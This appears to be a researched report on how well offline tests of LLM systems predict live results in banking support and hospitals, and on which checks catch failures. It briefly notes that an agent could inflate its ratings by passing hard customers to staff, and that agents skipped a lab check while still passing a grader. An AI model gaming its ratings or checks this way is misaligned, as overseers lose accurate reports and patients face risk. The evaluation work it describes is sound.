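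### Why the tests may have worked at Nubank

The Nubank tests resembled the agent's real work much more closely than medical exam questions resemble a conversation with a worried patient. They covered one common question, and the analysts who labelled the examples knew the bank's procedures. The tests also checked for faults that a customer would notice, such as failing to order a replacement card, which would usually annoy someone who needs one.

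Nubank also used live results to improve the agent, and the team cites low ratings from a group of customers as a reason for changing its design. By the later versions, the team had learned a lot about what customers disliked, whereas a hospital testing its first triage chatbot has no such experience.

The judges were imperfect, agreeing with the analysts on 73% to 89% of examples in the four tests for which the paper gives results. Their errors can average out over many conversations if the judge makes them equally often for every version. A judge biased towards one version's writing style would be a bigger problem.

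The versions also differed greatly in what they could do. V0 could only search help pages and transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could track a card and replace it. Almost any sensible test would rank a version that can solve the problem above one that can't. Predicting which of two similar versions customers will prefer is harder, and the overall correlation shows little about how well the tests did that.

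The correlation also rests on only 11 versions. The paper calls it strong but gives no coefficient in its text. If it were 0.8 and the versions were independent, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.95, but the versions were not independent because each built on earlier ones. The team also dropped weak-looking versions before launch, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of them.

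Nubank's other agents show that the size of an offline gain was a poor guide to the size of the live one:

| Agent | Fall in offline failures | Rise in customers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Overdue debt | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 11.3 and 15.0 points on two tests | 4.5 points |

If the debt agent had followed the same ratio as the card agent, its ratings would have risen by about 6 points instead of 40. The credit limit agent would have gained roughly 19 to 25 points instead of 4.5. The agents had different tests and starting points, so the comparison is rough. But a manager choosing which of the three projects to fund would have learned little from the offline figures.

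Nubank also evaluated its own product. Its live comparisons were controlled experiments, which reduces the risk of wishful thinking, but Nubank still chose the measures. Customers' ratings can miss serious errors, because people often don't know that an answer is wrong. Jake Moffatt, for example, might well have rated Air Canada's chatbot highly on the day it gave him the wrong answer about bereavement fares.

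Another weakness, Gupta and colleagues point out, is that an agent can raise its own ratings by passing difficult customers to staff. Some later versions did hand over frustrated customers sooner, but this can't be the main reason for the card agent's success, because the share of customers it helped without staff also rose.

### When the offline favourite did worse

T-Tech, another company that builds its own support agents, found that two of its offline measures favoured the wrong version. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe an agent that answers questions about a referral programme, which rewards customers for inviting friends. They trained several versions from the same model, Qwen3.6-27B:

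- **Imitation** learned from GPT-5.5's answers.
- **Style** earned a reward in training for following the templates that human operators use, as well as for accuracy.
- **Final** earned its reward mainly for stating facts that it could support from the company's documents and records.

The team tested them offline on 500 past requests and then ran a nine-day randomised trial with real customers:

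| Version | Flagged for fabrication or rule-breaking, offline | Addressed the customer's need, offline | Closed without an operator, live | Critical errors, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| Final | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 0.9% |

A manager would have chosen Imitation if the test was how often a version addressed the customer's need, and Style if the test was how closely its replies resembled those of experienced operators. Style beat Final in 74.2% of the direct comparisons that didn't end in a tie. The second test was misleading because similarity to operators' templates was the wrong thing to measure. The result can't be blamed simply on a bad judge, since the LLM that judged the comparisons had been calibrated against people's judgments.

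Only the fabrication test put the three versions in the same order as the share of conversations closed without an operator. With three versions, the orders would match by chance one time in six. They also no longer match when GPT-5.5 itself is included, because it had more answers flagged offline than Imitation or Final but closed slightly more conversations (85.2%) than any of the three versions.

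T-Tech made the final choice using the live trial, so it did not have to decide which offline test to trust. It then ran a larger live test against its old rule-based bot. Final closed 80.8% of conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. The share of customers who got in touch again within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so Final probably wasn't closing more conversations just by making people give up.

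The new bot's figure fell from 84.4% in the nine-day trial to 80.8%, while the old bot's stayed the same. Even when a live trial includes thousands of customers, results a short time later can differ by a few percentage points.

Here the offline test overstated how often the agent would make things up. Assessors who read 800 live conversations for each version found unsupported claims in 5.0% of Imitation's answers and 0.6% of Final's. The offline test used only requests that the old bot had failed to handle, which were probably harder, and it also flagged answers that broke rules. It correctly ranked Final above Imitation but understated the difference. Imitation had 1.6 times as many flagged answers as Final offline, and about eight times as many unsupported claims in live use.

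The agent also made mistakes that a general benchmark would be unlikely to test for. Assessors who reviewed 674 answers found cases where the agent confused the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it, or ignored signs that a customer was frustrated. The team turned the assessors' findings into new checks and used ten of these checks in training.

Like Nubank, T-Tech was evaluating its own system. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly used the offline test to choose between versions, which may have made its results too optimistic.

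### Epoch AI's test on its own work

General benchmarks resemble any particular job less than these companies' tests do, and high scores on them can be misleading even for current models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. The first round used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

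In November 2026 Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met the standard of work that Epoch would accept from its own staff, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Epoch's tasks tested research and design work offline, so they can't show how well the same models would advise a nurse or a claims handler. They are still evidence that the gap between benchmarks and professional work persisted after the models of 2024.

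Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why high benchmark scores may not predict performance on real tasks. Developers design many benchmarks to show progress over earlier models, so a high score may have little to do with human standards. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. Epoch's tasks required the models to find background information and use several tools, which benchmark questions often don't require.

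### Where the "37% gap" comes from

Companies that sell AI services often cite a single figure for the gap between test and live performance. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* reports a 37% gap for business AI agents and traces it to a paper that supposedly drew on live data from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability* credits the same figure to a 2026 analysis by Kili Technology. A blog post by Manthan attributes it to "recent industry data" and changes it to 37 percentage points, which is a different quantity. For example, a fall from 80% to 50% is a drop of 30 percentage points but a relative drop of 37.5%.

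*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), the paper behind Firstsource's claim, tested six agent designs on 300 business tasks, all offline. It did not measure the gap itself but attributes that finding to AWS research, citing a report under the wrong authors' names.

*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Shu, Das and colleagues, 2024) tested teams of LLM agents on 90 handcrafted scenarios. It used automated grading because having people try every conversation was "too expensive and not scalable for fast prototyping". The main result in its abstract is a 90% success rate on those scenarios, measured offline.

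The figure of 37 for the gap between the laboratory and live use may have come from a subtraction. In Mehta's summary of the AWS research, teams of agents succeeded 90% of the time and single agents 53% to 60%, and 90 minus 53 is 37. If this guess is right, the figure is the difference between two systems tested in the same laboratory.

Mehta's paper also compares test scores with "production success", which it measured by asking fifteen people with experience of deploying AI to rate how ready the agents seemed. A score combining accuracy with cost, speed, reliability and rule-following had a correlation of 0.83 with these ratings, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. No system went into live use, so the correlations reflect what these experts look for rather than outcomes for customers.

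Mehta also reports an earlier benchmark of customer service tasks, in which GPT-4-based agents succeeded on 60% of tasks when they tried once, but on only 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. The 25% doesn't measure a drop in live use, because the average customer would still have a 60% chance of success. The agents must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, because if every task had the same 60% chance each time, they would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 1.7% of tasks (0.6⁸). A test that runs each task once can't show which tasks the agents can do reliably.

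### What "95% of pilots fail" measured

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail is just as loosely connected to testing. Manthan traces it to an August 2025 MIT study and describes it as the share of companies' generative AI pilots that produced no measurable business value. A pilot with no measurable value hasn't necessarily failed. It can save each employee ten minutes a day without visibly affecting the company's accounts, and the company can't measure that saving if it never recorded how long the work took before the pilot.

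Other surveys give different figures. Mehta cites a company blog that says 10% of businesses successfully use generative AI in live work, and the chief executives in IBM's survey said a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. The figures are compatible because each is based on a different definition of success.

None of them compares a system's test results with its results in live use. An LLM could answer customers as well as its tests predicted and still count among the 95%, for example because it cost more to run than it saved.

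## Which checks find failures that benchmarks miss?

A firm that can't rely on a benchmark to predict live results can run its own checks, each of which measures a different part of the problem. In the table, e is again the share of outputs that are wrong, m is the share of wrong outputs that are accepted, and r is the share of right outputs that are rejected.

| Check | What goes in | What it measures | What it misses |
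|---|---|---|---|
| Test on real records | Stored cases | e | What people do with the output |
| Silent running | New cases as they arrive | e under current conditions | What people do with the output |
| User trial with seeded errors | Staff, and outputs with known mistakes | m and r | Behaviour when the outcome is real |
| Staged or randomised rollout | Live work | Use, errors and, if randomised, effects on outcomes | Rare harms |
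| Monitoring | Live outputs and users' reactions | Changes over time | Errors that neither users nor checkers notice |

### Real records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The model read the coded records of patients in north-west England, listed problems with their medicines and proposed what to do about each. An experienced clinician graded its output for 277 patients. The test was offline, so nobody's treatment changed.

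The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71, so it was 95.7% accurate at detecting whether a patient had a problem. But it identified all of a patient's problems and proposed the right action, or correctly proposed no action, in only 130 of the 277 cases (46.9%). A benchmark of yes-or-no questions would have measured only the first figure.

The researchers counted 178 failures in 148 patients. Only 25 were errors of fact, such as getting the ingredients of a heart drug wrong. The other 153 were errors of context:

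- acting on too little information (51)
- applying a guideline without allowing for the patient's situation (49)
- misunderstanding how care works in the UK (30)
- choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it (23)

For example, the model recommended restarting all four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier. Another patient took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model flagged this as a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, despite instructions that such duplicates are often deliberate.

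The six-to-one ratio of context errors to factual errors depends partly on how the failures are classified. Nine of the 51 failures in the first group involved overlooking a safety concern, such as a missing folic acid supplement, and could equally count as factual errors. Moving them would leave 144 context errors and 34 factual errors, still more than four to one. The records also contained no free-text notes, and the instructions pushed the model to be decisive, so the study's set-up probably caused some of the errors.

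The perfect detection rate is more doubtful. The clinician saw the model's output before judging each case and may have overlooked the same problems as the model. When the researchers repeated the test, the model flagged 37% of the patients it had first passed as safe, and failed to flag about 4% of those it had first flagged. At that rate, a second run would miss about seven of the 206 patients with a problem. A firm can reduce both weaknesses by having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's and by running every case several times.

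The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice, and that one could have caused severe harm. The researchers compared four open-weight models, and gpt-oss-120b did best. They did not include any leading commercial models.

### Silent running

Silent running tests a model on cases as they arrive, whereas stored records may describe last year's patients and rules. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model, apparently not an LLM, that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital ran it on 1,052 admissions over six months and stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. These predictions were easy to score against the actual length of each stay,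 but someone usually has to judge each answer when an LLM gives written advice.

*Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (Ke, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a nearly silent test of an LLM at Singapore General Hospital. PEACH ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, and drew on 35 of the hospital's protocols for preparing patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before asking PEACH the same questions. Its answers came too late to affect those patients, but staff could have remembered them when treating later patients.

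PEACH got 78 of 80 questions right. One wrong answer was to stop empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, one day before surgery instead of three. The hospital's protocol gave the three-day rule for the whole drug family but named only a related drug, dapagliflozin, as an example. After the team added empagliflozin to the text, PEACH answered correctly three times out of three. A general medical benchmark could not have found this problem, because the cause was the wording of one hospital's document.

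Ke and colleagues' final accuracy figure of 97.9% is less certain than their paper suggests. They asked each of the 80 questions three times and analysed the 240 answers as if they were independent. The figure also includes the question they had just fixed. Two errors in 80 questions are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

Silent running also doesn't suit a chatbot that needs to ask questions, because no patient or customer is there to answer them.

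### User trials

A trial with seeded errors measures m and r, and it need not take much of physicians' time. The automation-bias trial described earlier took 55 physician hours in total, excluding training. A hospital could run a similar test with its own staff and repeat it after a year to see whether they had become less careful.

Researchers can also study the mistakes a system makes on its own instead of planting errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer written dermatology questions, first alone and then with CORA, an LLM system that ran on Llama 4 Scout and cited its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

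CORA's own mistakes are more realistic than planted ones, but they provided few cases to study. The physician was right at first and CORA was wrong in only 48 of the 736 decisions. Planting errors produces more such cases in the same number of hours.

Planting errors in live work could endanger patients, so a firm needs other ways to detect over-reliance during that work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of it in mouse and keyboard activity. People who relied less on the LLM read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking its answer, while those who over-relied kept returning to that answer. These signs are ambiguous, since a careful employee may also return to an answer to check it.

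### Staged and randomised rollout

A staged rollout limits how many people a failure can affect before someone notices it. Stanford Medicine staged its rollout of ChatEHR, which lets staff ask an LLM about a patient's whole record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) report in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that the number of testers grew from 15 in January 2025 to about 150 by June. In September the hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians and asked them to watch a training video first.

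In earlier small pilots of two fixed tasks, reviewers found two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries written for nurses. An overall benchmark score for the model would not have shown that difference.

Before the full launch, the team checked 447 summaries from the pilot with an automated method that splits each summary into individual claims and looks for support for each one in the record. It found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary, compared with 2.33 in 719 summaries after the launch. The pilot error rate was therefore a good predictor of the later rate, probably because the users, records and questions were much the same.

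A staged rollout alone can't show whether the system improves decisions, because people who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. Shah and colleagues value the time saved at about $2.2 million a year, but they assume each query saves ten minutes. Randomising who gets access first, as Penda Health did in Kenya, would allow a fair comparison. This can be inexpensive if the firm already plans to introduce the system in stages and records the outcome it cares about.

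### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

Once a system is in general use, users' ratings are the easiest data to collect. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) used them to predict which answers clinicians would reject. The system, apparently ChatEHR, handled 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026. Clinicians gave a thumbs up or down to 1,196 of them (1.6%), and 878 of these ratings were usable.

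The researchers trained a simple statistical model to estimate, before the LLM answered, the risk that the answer would get a thumbs down. The model used the wording of the query, the user's profession and department, and which LLM would answer. They built and tuned it on the first 12 weeks of ratings, then tested it on the next 19, adding each week's ratings to the training data before predicting the next week's.

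Its AUROC was 0.719 (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), which means it rated a rejected answer as riskier than an accepted one about 72% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and using only the wording of the query achieved about 62%.

How useful this is depends on where the hospital sets the threshold for a warning:

| Threshold | Rejected answers flagged (of 168) | Accepted answers flagged (of 259) |
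|---|---|---|
| Strict | 22 | 3 |
| Middle | 138 | 125 |
| Loose | 167 | 248 |

Unell and colleagues suggest using the strict setting to withhold answers and the loose one to trigger extra checks. The strict setting is precise but misses 87% of rejections. The loose one flags 415 of 427 answers, so the hospital would have to run extra checks on nearly all of them.

Rejections are also an imperfect measure of errors. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 rated answers and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained of false information, and another said a one-line summary left out a pacemaker. The nurse practitioners may have needed less detail, or they may have missed similar mistakes. If they did miss mistakes, a model trained on ratings would direct extra checks to the physicians, who already notice errors, rather than to the nurse practitioners, who need the checks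 more.

Users' acceptance of an output also doesn't prove that it is accurate, as the ratings of AI Consult in Kenya showed. About two-thirds of users' ratings of ChatEHR were positive, although its summaries contained more than two unsupported claims on average. But few users gave ratings, and some of the unsupported claims may have been trivial.

### LLMs that check other LLMs

Employees can't reread every output, so many firms have another LLM grade some of them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that build AI agents and found that 74% used human review and 52% used LLM judges, often together. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that LLM judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but their reliability varied substantially between tasks.

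Seeded errors can test these judges too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted faults into records of what AI agents had done on clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of all faults, a set of fixed rules caught 71%, and the judges and rules together caught 97%.

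The rules also flagged nine such cases among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted. In each, the agent was right to order nothing, but it had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision, so it would have made the same choice for a patient who needed treatment. The grader missed this because it looks only at the final answer.

Omissions in notes are harder to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a system that checks a clinical note against the facts of the consultation. When the researchers removed one fact from each of a set of notes, the system caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. On real notes, it caught 51.7% of omissions but wrongly flagged 22.4% of complete notes. A clinic that planned its staffing around the first false-alarm rate would have to recheck about eight times as many complete notes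 as it expected. The full check cost about 45 US cents per note in the first test, so staff time spent on false alarms may cost more than the check itself.

### When the warning signal is wrong

Some checks appear on the user's screen while they decide. A general reminder that the model can make mistakes seems to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial in which the standard ChatGPT warning did not work for medical students.

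A more specific signal could help people see which answers to doubt. In a 2026 trial, similar in design to the automation-bias trial, 72 physicians receive advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors deliberately added. The trial tests a colour-coded confidence cue built from three other models. If half the physicians see the cue, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much physicians' scores vary), but it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

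Seeded errors may also make such a cue look better than it is. The other models are unlikely to repeat a mistake that a researcher planted in ChatGPT's answer, so they will often disagree with it. On a difficult real case, all four models might make the same mistake, and the cue would show high confidence in a wrong answer. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a related problem with methods that ask one model the same question repeatedly. Measured uncertainty is lowest when the model repeats the same false claim every time, and users may assume that text without a warning has been checked.

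Chanda and colleagues' trial suggests that false reassurance from citations could lead physicians to abandon correct answers. The physicians judged whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) if they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, and in 2 of 25 (8%) if they saw no support. The groups are small, and the questions with convincing citations may have been harder, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

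Those two percentages can still illustrate when a cue helps. If it flags a share c of wrong answers, then:

wrong answers accepted = c × 8% + (1 − c) × 65%

Suppose physicians would accept 40% of wrong answers without a cue (an invented figure). A cue that flags 80% of the wrong answers would cut acceptance to about 19%, but one that flags only 30% would raise it to about 48%. The cue has to flag at least 44% of the wrong answers to reduce acceptance.

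A cue that often marks good advice as doubtful could also lead users to reject that advice more often. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 77% of cases if they saw support for it and in 34% if they didn't.

The form of an uncertainty signal also affects how people use the AI. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty in the relations between facts made them less likely to follow links or search the web. A firm should therefore test a warning signal with its own users, including on cases where the signal is wrong.

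### How many cases reveal a rare harm?

Suppose a system seriously harms one patient in 1,000, and that each case is independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is 0.999ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a hospital needs 0.999ⁿ to be 5% or less:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

By the same reasoning, if a check finds no harm in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. So 300 cases without harm can't rule out a harm that affects one patient in 100.

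Most of the checks above used far fewer than 2,995 cases. Ke and colleagues calculated that they needed 73, which is enough to estimate an accuracy of about 95% to within five percentage points. But 73 cases have only a 7% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The NHS model had a perfect score on 206 patients, but even that result is compatible with missing 18 in every 1,000 problems.

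Seeing one case is also the easiest goal:

| Goal, for a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of seeing at least one | 2,995 |
| The same, if reviewers recognise only half of the harms | About 6,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within half its value either way | About 15,400 |
| 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000 in a randomised trial | About 47,000 |

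The last row assumes two equal groups. Few firms could run a trial that large before launch, so most have to look for rare harms while the system is in use. A busy system soon produces enough cases. ChatEHR's pilot had about 3,000 sessions, which gave a 95% chance that a one-in-1,000 harm occurred at least once. Someone would have had to review every session to be sure of finding it. The team audited 447 summaries, which had a 36% chance of including one.

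Reviewers can save time by concentrating on risky cases. In the NHS study, 8,326 of 200,000 patients (4.2%) had at least one standard warning sign for unsafe prescribing. If all the harm fell on this group, their risk would be 2.4%, and reviewing about 124 of them would give the same 95% chance of finding at least one case as reviewing 2,995 patients at random. But reviewing only this group would miss any harm that affects only the other 96%, so some of the sample should still be random.
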